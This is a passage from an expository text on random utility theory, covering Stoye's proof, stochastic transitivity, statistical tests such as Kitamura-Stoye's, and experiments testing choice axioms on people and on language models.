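
McFadden and Richter proved over several pages that ARSP is sufficient as well as necessary. Stoye (2019) proves the same result in one paragraph in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*. He writes the observed choice probabilities as a vector Π, with one entry for each option on each menu. Each preference ordering gives a vector R of the same length, with a 1 for the highest-ranked option on each menu and 0s elsewhere. The choices fit a random utility model exactly when Π is a weighted average of these vectors, because the weights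 are then the probabilities of the orderings.

A list of choices becomes a vector T that records how many times each choice appears. ARSP then states that T·Π ≤ max T·R for every T whose entries are whole numbers, zero or above, where T·Π multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the maximum is over the orderings. The proof widens the range of T until the result follows:

1. Dividing both sides by a positive whole number preserves the inequality, so it also holds when the entries of T are fractions.
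2. Fractions come as close as we like to any number, so it holds for all entries that are zero or above.
3. Adding a constant to every entry of T raises both sides by that constant times the number of menus, because the entries of Π and of each R add up to one on every menu. Any T with negative entries can be shifted until it has none, so the inequality holds for every T.
4. If Π were not a weighted average of the R vectors, a flat surface would separate it from all of them. Some T would then give T·Π a higher value than every T·R, which step 3 rules out.

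The proof does not require the R vectors to come from preference orderings. Stoye notes that they could represent any other finite set of fixed choice rules, so the same argument gives a test of whether an agent draws at random from those rules.

### The shape of the data that fit

The set of all weighted averages of finitely many points is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Here every corner is the choice pattern of a fixed preference ordering. A deterministic utility function without ties can therefore produce only the corners, while random utility can produce every point in the polytope.

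A mixture of two random utility models is always another random utility model, because any point between two points of the polytope is also in the polytope. Single-scale models lack this property. If an agent uses one logit model on half its draws and another on the rest, its overall choices may violate IIA, as the commuter's did.

One can test whether data lie in the polytope using either its corners or its faces. The corner test searches for probabilities over orderings that reproduce the data, which Border sets up as a linear programme with one unknown per ordering. To use the faces, one checks a linear inequality for each. Falmagne's theorem supplies these inequalities when the data cover every menu. When some menus are missing, ARSP gives an inequality for each of infinitely many lists, though *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) emphasises that many of these are redundant.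 A finite set with one inequality per face would be enough, but Stoye warns that finding it usually takes too much computation.

Choices observed from only some menus fit a random utility model exactly when one can fill in probabilities for the missing menus so that no Block-Marschak polynomial is negative. Turansick therefore treats the polynomials as unknowns and searches for nonnegative values that match the observed choices. With ten options, this requires 5,120 unknowns, instead of the millions needed to give every preference ordering its own probability.

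### Choices from pairs

Many studies offer only two options at a time. The Block-Marschak inequalities cannot test random utility on such data by themselves, because they compare choices from menus of different sizes. Pairwise choices can still rule out random utility, although the restriction on them is weaker than one might expect.

If an agent draws each of the three portfolio orderings, a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, with probability one third, it picks a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if an agent picks a over b and b over c at least half the time each, it also picks a over c at least half the time.

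Random utility does limit how strong a cycle can be. Write p(ab) for the probability of choosing a over b. No ordering can rank a above b, b above c and c above a, so ARSP gives

p(ab) + p(bc) + p(ca) ≤ 2.

If an agent chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 0.7, no random utility model can fit its choices, because the three probabilities total 2.1 and the limit is 2. Regularity also rules out this cycle, because it says that adding an option to a set cannot raise the probability of choosing any option already there. The agent chooses each option only 30 per cent of the time in one of its two pairs, so it could choose that option from {a, b, c} with probability at most 0.3. The three probabilities would then sum to at most 0.9, when they must sum to one.

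Going round the cycle in the other direction gives a lower limit of 1 for the same sum. That is equivalent to p(ac) ≤ p(ab) + p(bc). Economists call these conditions triangle inequalities because they resemble the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. Border shows that a cycle with the same probability α in every pair fits a random utility model whenever α lies between one third and two thirds. Each of the three orderings in the example then has probability α − 1/3, and each of their reversals has 2/3 − α.

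The three probabilities p(ab), p(bc) and p(ca) define a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are orderings, and the other two are perfect cycles in opposite directions. The triangle inequalities cut off the two cyclic corners and leave two thirds of the volume, so three probabilities picked at random would satisfy them two times in three. In longer cycles, the preference at each step can be stronger. An agent that draws with equal probability from the ten rotations of one ordering of ten options prefers each option to the next 90 per cent of the time, and the last to the first equally often.

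McCausland and Marley (2024), in *On the Multiplicative Inequality*, connect these conditions to regularity. Regularity implies the triangle inequalities. Yves Sprumont proved in 2022 that any pairwise choices satisfying these inequalities can be extended to larger menus without violating regularity. Stoye notes that the triangle inequalities are also sufficient for random utility when there are at most five options.

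With more options, more inequalities apply, and their number soon becomes unmanageable. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that mathematicians have a complete list only for up to seven options. For eight options, the polytope has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 faces. The paper instead describes the polytope as a projection of a larger but simpler one, built from network flows like those in the proof of Falmagne's theorem.

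### Grades of stochastic transitivity

Single-scale models restrict pairwise choices much more tightly. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate at which a beats c to be at least the larger of those two rates. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires, roughly, that it be at least the smaller one. The table shows what each condition implies if a beats b 60 per cent of the time and b beats c 80 per cent of the time.

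| Condition | Models that always satisfy it | Implied p(ac) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds multiply | Logit | Exactly 0.857 |
| Strong transitivity | All single-scale models | At least 0.8 |
| Moderate transitivity | Also Thurstone models with correlated noise | Above 0.6 |
| Weak transitivity | All of the above | At least 0.5 |
| Triangle inequality | All random utility models | At least 0.4 |

A single-scale model satisfies strong transitivity because the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores and never falls as the gap widens. If a's score is at least b's, and b's is at least c's, then the gap between a and c is at least as wide as the gap between a and b or between b and c. A random utility model can produce the 0.4 in the last row by assigning probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b.

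An example from L. J. Savage suggests that strong transitivity is too strict. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony and would pick each half the time. The child always prefers a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one. Strong transitivity then implies that the child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony, even though a bell seems too minor to decide that choice.

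He and Natenzon (2023) show in *Moderate Utility* that moderate transitivity is equivalent to a model that allows for this. The probability of choosing a over b rises with (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b), where u is a fixed utility function and d measures how different the two options are. The two bicycles are so alike that a small gap in utility decides the choice, but the same gap matters little between a bicycle and the pony. In a Thurstone model with correlated noise, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Moderate transitivity is still much stricter than weak transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c 95 per cent of the time each, weak transitivity allows a to beat c only 51 per cent of the time, while moderate transitivity does not. The triangle inequality also rules this out, so weak transitivity and random utility each allow choices that the other forbids.

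Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequalities, and therefore random utility for up to five options. It does not imply random utility for six, as He and Natenzon show with an example in which some choices are certain. The agent always picks a and b over c, d over e and f, a over f, and b over e. In one instance of their formula, it picks c over d 52 per cent of the time, e over a 44 per cent and f over b 44 per cent. An ordering that respects the certain choices can include at most one of these three rankings. For example, an ordering with c above d must also put b above c and d above f, so it cannot put f above b. Under random utility, the three probabilities should therefore add up to at most one, but they add up to 1.4.

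A single-scale model can also fit every pairwise choice and still fail on larger menus. McCausland and Marley discuss a restriction that holds whenever the options' utilities vary independently of one another. The probability of choosing an option from two menus combined must be at least the product of its probabilities on each. They recount a counterexample by Corbin and Marley in which a researcher has a post for either a graduate student or a research assistant, with equal probability. The researcher ranks three candidates x, y, z for the first post and in reverse order for the second. Every pairwise choice is then an even split, which satisfies every condition in the table and fits a logit model with equal scores. But the researcher never chooses y from all three candidates, whereas that model predicts a probability of one third and independence alone requires at least one quarter.

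## Testing the axioms, and the results in people

Random utility restricts choice probabilities, but an experiment measures only frequencies, which can violate an inequality that the underlying probabilities satisfy. Suppose an agent is offered each pair 20 times and picks a over b, b over c and c over a 14 times each. The three frequencies add up to 2.1, while random utility allows the probabilities to add up to at most 2. But if the true probabilities were all two thirds, which random utility permits, about a third of such experiments would still give a total of 2.1 or more. If the agent made the same choices 1,400 times out of 2,000 for each pair, the total would again be 2.1, but a total that high would almost never occur by chance.

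A test has to assess all the inequalities together rather than one at a time, because a large collection of menus has thousands of them and a few will probably fail by chance.

### The Kitamura-Stoye test

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, based their test on a single number, the distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest choice probabilities that fit random utility. In the example, the nearest point of the polytope lowers each of the three frequencies from 0.7 to 0.667. In symbols, the test statistic is

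J = N × min ‖p̂ − p‖²,

where p̂ is the list of observed frequencies, p ranges over the polytope and N is the number of observations. Kitamura and Stoye actually measure the distance to a cone, which consists of the polytope and all its rescaled copies. Both distances are zero for the same data.

If J is zero, the frequencies fit random utility exactly. If J is positive, the researcher needs to know how large it could become by chance. Researchers usually estimate this with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the statistic for each. An ordinary bootstrap fails here for two reasons.

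Frequencies outside the polytope describe an agent that violates random utility. Resampling from them shows how chance would affect the wrong kind of agent, so the resampled frequencies have to centre on a point that fits the model. The effect of chance also depends on where the true probabilities lie. Sampling error hardly ever carries the frequencies outside the polytope if the true probabilities are deep inside it, but it usually does if they are at a point where many faces meet. The data are not enough to tell whether an inequality holds exactly or by a small margin.

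Kitamura and Stoye handle the second problem by requiring every ordering to have at least a small weight. This moves the faces inwards, so that the test treats an inequality with very little room as if it had none. The minimum weight shrinks as the sample grows. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find the point in the tightened set that is nearest to the observed frequencies.
2. Resample the choices many times, and shift the resampled frequencies so that they centre on that point.
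3. Measure the distance from each shifted set of frequencies to the tightened set.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value, commonly below 0.05, counts against random utility.

They applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999, taking seven or eight years at a time. They treated each year's prices and budget as a menu, and the households as a population with varied tastes. The estimated choice probabilities usually lay outside the set that random utility allows, but never by a statistically significant amount (the lowest p-value was 0.13). In one case, two shares that should total at most 1 added up to 1.006. When prices change little between years, the true total is only just below 1, so sampling error often pushes the estimate above 1. A test can also fail to reject because it is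 weak, although this one detected violations reasonably well in simulations.

### Making the test fast enough to use

Finding the nearest point is difficult because Kitamura and Stoye's method first lists every ordering, and n options have n factorial orderings. Chang and colleagues calculate that storing the orderings of 13 options would take 60.7 gigabytes, even at one bit for each pairwise comparison. With 25 options, there are more than 10²⁵ orderings. Chang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether choice probabilities lie in the polytope is NP-hard. This means that a method that did it quickly in every case could be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists think that is impossible.

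Practical methods therefore try to avoid the full list. Smeulders (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, used the fact that the nearest point is a mixture of relatively few orderings. Column generation finds them as follows:

1. Start with a few orderings and find the mixture of them that is nearest to the data.
2. Look for an ordering whose choice pattern lies further in the direction of the data than that mixture does.
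3. If there is one, add it and repeat. If there is none, the mixture is the nearest point in the whole set.

Searching for a new ordering takes most of the computation. Smeulders first tries a shortcut that builds an ordering by inserting one item at a time in the best available position, and runs an exact search only when the shortcut finds nothing. The bootstrap requires only a count of how many distances exceed the observed one, so the program can stop working on a sample once it has established whether that sample's distance does. Giving every ordering a minimum weight in the tightening step would require the full list, so Smeulders gives the minimum weight to only 1,000 orderings.

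Earlier programs could not handle more than eight years of the British data. The column generation method that Smeulders and colleagues published in 2021 took 27 seconds on average for ten years and about nine minutes for fifteen, with three categories of goods.

In November 2026 Chang and colleagues replaced the search for a new ordering with a route-finding problem. In the network from Fiorini's proof, each ordering is a route between the empty set and the full set, so a shortest-path algorithm can find the best one. They also wrote an algorithm that works directly with the Block-Marschak polynomials. Their coefficients follow a repeating pattern, so the algorithm does not need to store them all. Both algorithms consist of many simple calculations that a graphics processor can do in parallel.

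Chang and colleagues tried the route-finding method on pilot data that Dean and colleagues had collected to study choice overload. The data covered 25 options, including a default, and 301 menus. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the best earlier method took 57 hours and the new one about 25 minutes. The p-value was 0.139, so the data did not reject random utility. An analysis of the default's choice frequencies alone gave a p-value of 0.108. When Chang and colleagues repeated the tests on random subsets of 12 options plus the default, at least three quarters of the p-values were as high as those from the full data or higher. Leaving out options can therefore hide evidence against the model.

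Memory now limits how many options the tests can handle. The network for 25 options has about 419 million lines, and each further option more than doubles the number. On a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, the route-finding method can handle up to 35 options and the Block-Marschak method up to 24. Column generation, an earlier method, does not have this limit, but it failed to finish within seven days on one problem with 35 options, even though every menu had only two options.

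### Every menu, one person at a time

A person cannot make 2,000 choices from each menu, so experiments on individuals have much less data. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020), McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 possible menus of two or more lotteries from a set of five. They mixed in 40 choices among other lotteries to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers, and paid out on one randomly selected choice. They believed they were the first to test the full set of Block-Marschak inequalities directly on choices from every menu.

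They calculated how much each person's choices changed the probability that the person satisfies random utility, rather than a p-value. Before any data were included, their unrestricted model gave random utility a probability of about 6 per cent, because the inequalities rule out most sets of choice probabilities. The data could therefore raise that probability by a factor of at most about 17, but could lower it by any factor.

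| Effect of a person's choices on the probability of random utility | People |
|---|---|
| Raised it 2.7 to 3.5 times | 22 |
| Raised it by a smaller factor | 93 |
| Lowered it by a factor of less than 2.7 | 17 |
| Lowered it by a factor of 2.7 to 20 | 5 |
| Lowered it by a factor of more than 50 | 4 |

The evidence leans towards random utility for 115 people, but for most of them it is too weak to mean much. It is strong only for the four people in the bottom row, and for them it goes against the model. The combined data are more informative. If each person has the same chance of satisfying random utility, the most plausible values for that chance are between 0.8 and 0.96.

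This result mostly supports regularity. Before the data came in, about 73 per cent of the sets of choice probabilities that satisfied regularity also satisfied the remaining Block-Marschak inequalities, and the data hardly changed that figure. Six choices per menu were too few to test what random utility adds to regularity.

### One menu per person

Asking many people about each subject only once avoids the effects of fatigue and memory. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, surveyed 1,042 Canadian adults on 32 subjects, including pizzas, flights, paintings and phone plans. Each subject had five options, which form 26 menus of two or more. Each participant saw one menu per subject, so about 40 people chose from each menu.

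For most topics, the evidence slightly favoured random utility or was close to neutral, even though the researchers had designed some menus to provoke known violations. The combined evidence from all 32 topics favoured random utility much more strongly than the evidence from any single topic. Different menus within a topic went to different people, so no one's earlier choice could affect a later one from the same options.

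Strong stochastic transitivity, which all single-scale models imply, had less consistent support. The data were strong evidence for it in some kinds of choice and strong evidence against it in others, such as how to divide a $100 donation among charities. A population can fail this condition even if every member satisfies it, so the failures are evidence against a single scale for the whole population, but not necessarily against a separate scale for each person.

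A mixture of random utility models is also a random utility model, so if a population's pooled choices violate the inequalities, at least one member's choices must violate them too. But the pooled choices can satisfy the inequalities even if no member's choices do. Suppose half the population always prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and the other half has the opposite cycle. Nobody has a transitive ordering, but every pair splits evenly, which random utility allows. The same thing can happen when a researcher pools one person's choices over time, and this possibility is central to a long dispute about whether people's preferences are transitive.

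### The dispute over intransitive choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five lotteries to produce cycles in people's choices. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each lottery after that raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people choosing between neighbouring lotteries to ignore the small difference in chances and take the larger prize. He expected the difference between the first and last to be hard to ignore, so that people would take the last, which has the higher average payoff. Some participants chose this way, and Tversky concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

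Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober pointed out in 2011 that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky's criterion, even if every choice comes from a transitive ordering. They tested instead whether the choice frequencies fitted a mixture of transitive orderings, and found that such a mixture could explain much of the evidence for intransitivity. Their data came from 18 people who chose 20 times from each pair in sets of lotteries like Tversky's. McCausland and colleagues report that a later analysis of these data found evidence worth mentioning against even weak stochastic transitivity for only two of the 18.

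A random utility model can fit people's pairwise choices well even if nobody's ordering changes, so a good fit is limited evidence that people draw from several orderings. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows that a population whose members each have fixed scores and choose with noise can produce any pairwise choice probabilities that a random utility model can.

Michael Birnbaum made a different objection, that pooled frequencies can hide real cycles. A person might have one cycle on some days and the opposite cycle on others, like the two halves of the population above. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumed that each choice was an independent draw from the same distribution, but Birnbaum argued that people may hold a preference for a while and then change it. In a 2012 reanalysis, he found signs of this in eight of the 18 people.

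McCausland and colleagues checked the same assumption in their experiment. Twelve of the 141 people had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about seven. One of the twelve switched from one lottery to the other exactly once in all ten pairs, which looks like a single change of mind. Separate queries to a language model do not have this problem if the model keeps no memory of earlier ones.

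### True-and-error models

Birnbaum's alternative separates changes of preference from mistakes. In a true-and-error model, a person has a fixed true preference within each session, which may be different in the next session, and sometimes responds against it by mistake. The researcher presents each pair twice per session. If q is the proportion of sessions in which the person truly prefers a to b, and e is the error rate for that pair, then

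P(a both times) = q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e²,

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The second formula does not contain q, so the rate of reversals within a session gives the error rate. The first formula then gives q. The table compares two people who both pick option a half the time overall: one who draws a new ordering for every choice, and one who holds a preference for the whole session and makes errors 10 per cent of the time.

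| Two answers in one session | New draw for every choice | Preference held for the session |
|---|---|---|
| a both times | 25% | 41% |
| One of each | 50% | 18% |
| b both times | 25% | 41% |

The overall frequencies are identical, so a test that uses only those frequencies cannot distinguish these two people. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) makes the same point about choices between lotteries. A model can match how often a person chooses each option from every menu and still fail to reproduce how choices on different trials are related. The paper therefore tests models by simulating whole sequences of choices and comparing their patterns with those in people's actual choices.

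True-and-error models also help distinguish intransitive preferences from cycles caused by error. A person with the ordering a, b, c who makes errors 10 per cent of the time will show a cycle in 9 per cent of single runs through the three pairs. The same person will show the same cycle twice in one session less than 1 per cent of the time, so cycles that repeat within sessions are evidence of intransitive preferences. In Birnbaum and Bahra's 2012 experiments of this kind, very few people showed systematic intransitivity, but most violated the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution.

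Errors can also make someone with a single transitive ordering fail a test of random utility. Suppose a person ranks a above b and b above c, but chooses the lower-ranked option 5 per cent of the time between a and b or between b and c, and 20 per cent of the time between a and c. The person then picks a over b and b over c with probability 0.95 each, and c over a with probability 0.2. The total is 2.1, above the limit of 2. A rejection based on pairwise frequencies may therefore reflect uneven errors instead of intransitive preferences.

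### Choices that settle with practice

A more recent experiment suggests that the distribution behind people's choices can change during a single session. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. Participants got no feedback and could avoid a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, they chose faster, and 57.5 per cent of them made choices that fitted a single strict ordering, nearly twice the proportion in the first round.

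About a quarter of the participants were consistent with one ordering across all 75 decisions, if ties were allowed. Roughly half of these people needed at least one tie. Davidson and Marschak had warned that treating reversals as indifference would make indifference appear everywhere, but here indifference explained the reversals of only a minority of participants. For many of the others, pooling the five rounds would mix early, less consistent choices with later ones that fit a single ordering. A random utility model might fit the pooled frequencies well, but it would misdescribe how these people chose by the end.

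## Tests of choice axioms on language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without the fatigue and memory that limit experiments on people. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues ran a full test of random utility on two inexpensive models, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The options were 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. The researchers prompted each model to act as a buyer spending its own money and to reply with only the number of the watch it chose. They used every menu of two or three watches and a 3 per cent sample of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. Each model was queried 2,000 times per menu and so made about 17.6 million choices.

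The test rejected random utility for both models, with p-values that round to 0.000. The distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest choice probabilities that fit random utility was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### How large the departure is

With this many answers, even a slight departure from random utility would produce a tiny p-value, so the p-value is almost no guide to the size of the departure. The distance does measure that size. It is the square root of the sum of squared gaps between observed and fitted probabilities over every option on every menu, so it grows with the number of menus and needs rescaling.

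Dividing each distance by the square root of 8,807 gives a typical distance per menu of 0.14 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.08 for DeepSeek. On a two-option menu, a distance of 0.14 means that about 10 per cent of the choices would have to switch to fit the model, and 0.08 means about 5 per cent. The departures may be larger on some menus and absent from others.

Sampling error explains little of this. The intervals that Chang and colleagues calculate imply that if a model's true choice probabilities fitted random utility, its observed distance would usually be below 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.8 for DeepSeek. The choice-overload data from people have a distance of 2.30, or 0.13 per menu, which is nearly the same as GPT-6 Luna's per-menu distance. But the test did not reject random utility for the human data, so we can be confident that the gap is real only for the language model.

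DeepSeek's smaller distance does not show that its choices are more sensible, because a model that picked uniformly at random from every menu would have a distance of zero. Such a model would behave as if it drew every preference ordering with equal probability. DeepSeek's choices do seem to have been more random than GPT-6 Luna's. More varied answers widen the confidence interval, and the widths of the two models' intervals imply that two answers to the same menu would differ about 70 per cent of the time for DeepSeek and slightly less than half the time for GPT-6 Luna. The difference between the two models' distances is also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

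### Six narrower tests

A single distance does not show which choices violate random utility, or why. Buchanan and Foster tested narrower properties one at a time on twelve models that were available in June 2026 and answer without reasoning first. Seven have public weights: Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 from Google, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and Ministral 3. The other five are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two GPT models date from 2024, so the set mixes generations.

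Each menu offered portfolios from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent. The researchers read the logits of the seven open models directly, which avoided sampling error. For the other models, they mostly estimated probabilities from 20 to 50 answers per menu. Every index in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model satisfies the property completely.

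| Property | What the model must do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Have no cycle in its more likely choices from three pairs | 0.857 | 1.000 |
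| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IIA | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The perfect scores for monotonicity mean only that, when one portfolio was better in both respects, every model was more likely to choose it. The open models' preference was much stronger than the index requires. On such menus it averaged about 6 logits after correction for position, which corresponds to a probability above 99 per cent of choosing the better portfolio.

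### Position effects

The reflexivity test offers the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B, so only the label or the position can affect the answer. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with a score of 0.836, or roughly 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning one label typically received more than 95 per cent of the choices. Most of the open models favoured the first option, but Gemma 4 favoured the second.

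Buchanan and Foster point out that choosing by position has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, but matters when they are close. They showed pairs of portfolios to the seven open models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons that required trading return against risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility.

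When four of the models had to explain their thinking before answering, the position effect grew in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. With two equally good portfolios, that increase would make the model choose the first one 93 per cent of the time instead of 54 per cent. In Qwen 3 8B the effect also changed direction.

Researchers can deal with position effects in two ways. They can treat "portfolio A, listed first" and "portfolio A, listed second" as different options, but two first-listed options can never appear on the same menu, so data from pairs no longer contain any cycles of three options to test. They can also average over orders, as Chang and colleagues did by shuffling.

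Averaging over list orders treats the options equally, but it can itself create a violation of random utility. Suppose a model gives watches A, B and C fixed scores of 3, 2 and 0, adds 2 to whichever comes first and picks the highest total. From {A, B} it picks the first-listed watch, so with shuffling it picks A half the time. When C is added, A wins with 5 if A comes first, and B wins with 4 if B comes first. If C comes first, the bonus lifts it only to 2, so A wins with 3. Adding C therefore raises A's share from half to two thirds, which random utility doesn't allow.

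Adding an inferior watch has raised A's share from a half to two thirds. This violates regularity, so no random utility model fits the choices, even though the language model making them has a single fixed ranking and a simple bias. The rejections for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek could therefore come partly from position effects, despite the shuffling meant to reduce them.

### What a failure of IIA rules out

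All twelve models violated IIA to some degree. For a single menu, an index of 0.920 means adding the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. These violations rule out a logit model with the same scores on every menu, but they do not by themselves rule out random utility, which allows the odds to change, as they did for the commuter with two buses. A violation of regularity would rule out both.

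Buchanan and Foster did not test regularity, but their design nearly does, because the third portfolio is worse than both others and a sensible model will seldom pick it. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A over B 60 per cent of the time, and picks the third portfolio 2 per cent of the time when it is offered. Regularity then requires A's new share to be between 58 and 60 per cent, since neither A nor B may gain share when the third is added. The odds of A against B, which were 1.5, must therefore stay between 1.45 and 1.58, so a change by a factor of 15 would be far outside the limit.

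When a model is nearly certain of its choice, however, its odds can change greatly while the probabilities hardly move. If it picks B only once in a thousand choices, the odds against B can rise fifteenfold without either portfolio gaining share. Determining whether the recorded failures also contradict random utility would require the choice probabilities before and after the third portfolio appeared, which the index does not preserve.

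The index also makes decisive models look less consistent. Gemma 4 had the lowest IIA score and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, but an extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma 4's logits nearly forty times as far as Llama's. Measured in percentage points of expected return, adding the third portfolio shifted the gap between the other two by roughly 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama, so Llama was the less consistent of the two by this measure.

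### Transitivity, and how random choice can pass

Buchanan and Foster found few cycles. The lowest transitivity score, 0.857, was for Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose probabilities they estimated from 25 answers per menu. With so few answers, chance can reverse the apparent preference between two similar portfolios and create a cycle. Among the open models, whose logits they could read, the scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000.

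A genuine cycle would violate weak stochastic transitivity and so rule out every single-scale model, but it would rule out random utility only if it also violated a triangle inequality. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested both conditions on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to follow a user's requests.

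The experiment used five sets of five gambles, including three of Tversky's. Each model chose from every pair within a set in both orders, under six ways of writing the chances and prizes, and with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 choices in total, with 20 from each model for each pair in each format. The published list of seeds repeats one number, so two of those 20 choices are probably duplicates.

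For each model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated how well each condition predicted the choices, compared with an unrestricted model that allows any probabilities. They counted a violation when the unrestricted model predicted the choices at least 3.16 times better. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons showed a violation, ten of random utility and one of weak transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from prompts that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. Random utility was the best description in most cases.

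This is weaker support for random utility than it seems, because a model with no preferences could also pass. If it always answered "Gamble 1", pooling the two orders would give ten choices of each gamble in every pair, and an even split satisfies both conditions. Such a model would pass even though only about 5 per cent of all possible pairwise choice probabilities for five options fit random utility.

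All 11 violations came from chat or instruct versions. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made those models' answers more variable. The base models may also have passed more easily because their answers depended less on the gambles. Separating the two explanations would require a test that a model fails if it is indifferent or chooses by position, such as whether it prefers a gamble with both a better chance and a larger prize.

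### Tests that look for a single ordering

Deterministic tests take the opposite approach to random choice and look for one fixed ordering behind all the answers. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied such a test in October 2024 to 39 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. These models are about two years older than GPT-6 Luna.

The models rated five moral statements from 0 to 5, including one about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model first rated the statements freely, then completed 160 rounds in which it had to choose from 100 complete sets of ratings. A rule similar to a household budget limited the available sets, so moving one rating in the preferred direction meant compromising on another. The rule changed from round to round, which revealed how the model traded the statements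 off against each other.

Economists test choices of this kind with the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It forbids cycles in which each choice was at least as good as the next and one was strictly better. Few long records pass perfectly, so Seror used an index of how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions. Even a consistent model could get a less-than-perfect score, because the 100 sets on offer might not have included its preferred one. For each model, Seror compared the index with those of 1,000 simulated agents choosing at random from the same menus.

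Of the 39 models, two did better than 99 per cent of the random agents, seven did better than 95 per cent, and nine did better than 90 per cent. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95 per cent threshold and about four the 90 per cent threshold, so some models' choices probably had structure. The other 30 models were not clearly distinguishable from random choosers. Some picked the first option in every round, and one Mistral model added a note that its selection was random. Seror emphasises that the seven models above the 95 per cent threshold included at least one from each main provider, but they also included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

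Failing this test is evidence against a single fixed ordering but not against random utility, since a model that drew a new ordering for every answer could also contradict itself. Testing random utility requires repeated answers to the same menus, as in the watch experiment, but here the models answered each menu only once.

### Measuring a risk attitude and installing one

A model's choices are stronger evidence of a preference if a simple rule predicts how they change with the content of the options. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function described earlier, expected return minus β times expected squared return. In the open models, it explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps, after correction for position.

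All twelve models were risk averse. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3, a difference large enough to change decisions. Ministral would favour a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent over one with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent, while Qwen would favour the second.

In Buchanan and Foster's sample question, the estimates imply that all twelve models would favour portfolio B, which has the higher return and the higher risk. However, Ministral would pick B about 55 per cent of the time, and Gemma 4 more than 99.9 per cent.

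Some of these risk attitudes depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers replaced the sentences in the prompt with a compact list of the same figures, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is nearly risk-neutral. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried. A single number therefore describes Gemma 4's risk attitude in this task fairly well, but an estimate for Llama 3.1 8B applies only to the prompt used to obtain it.

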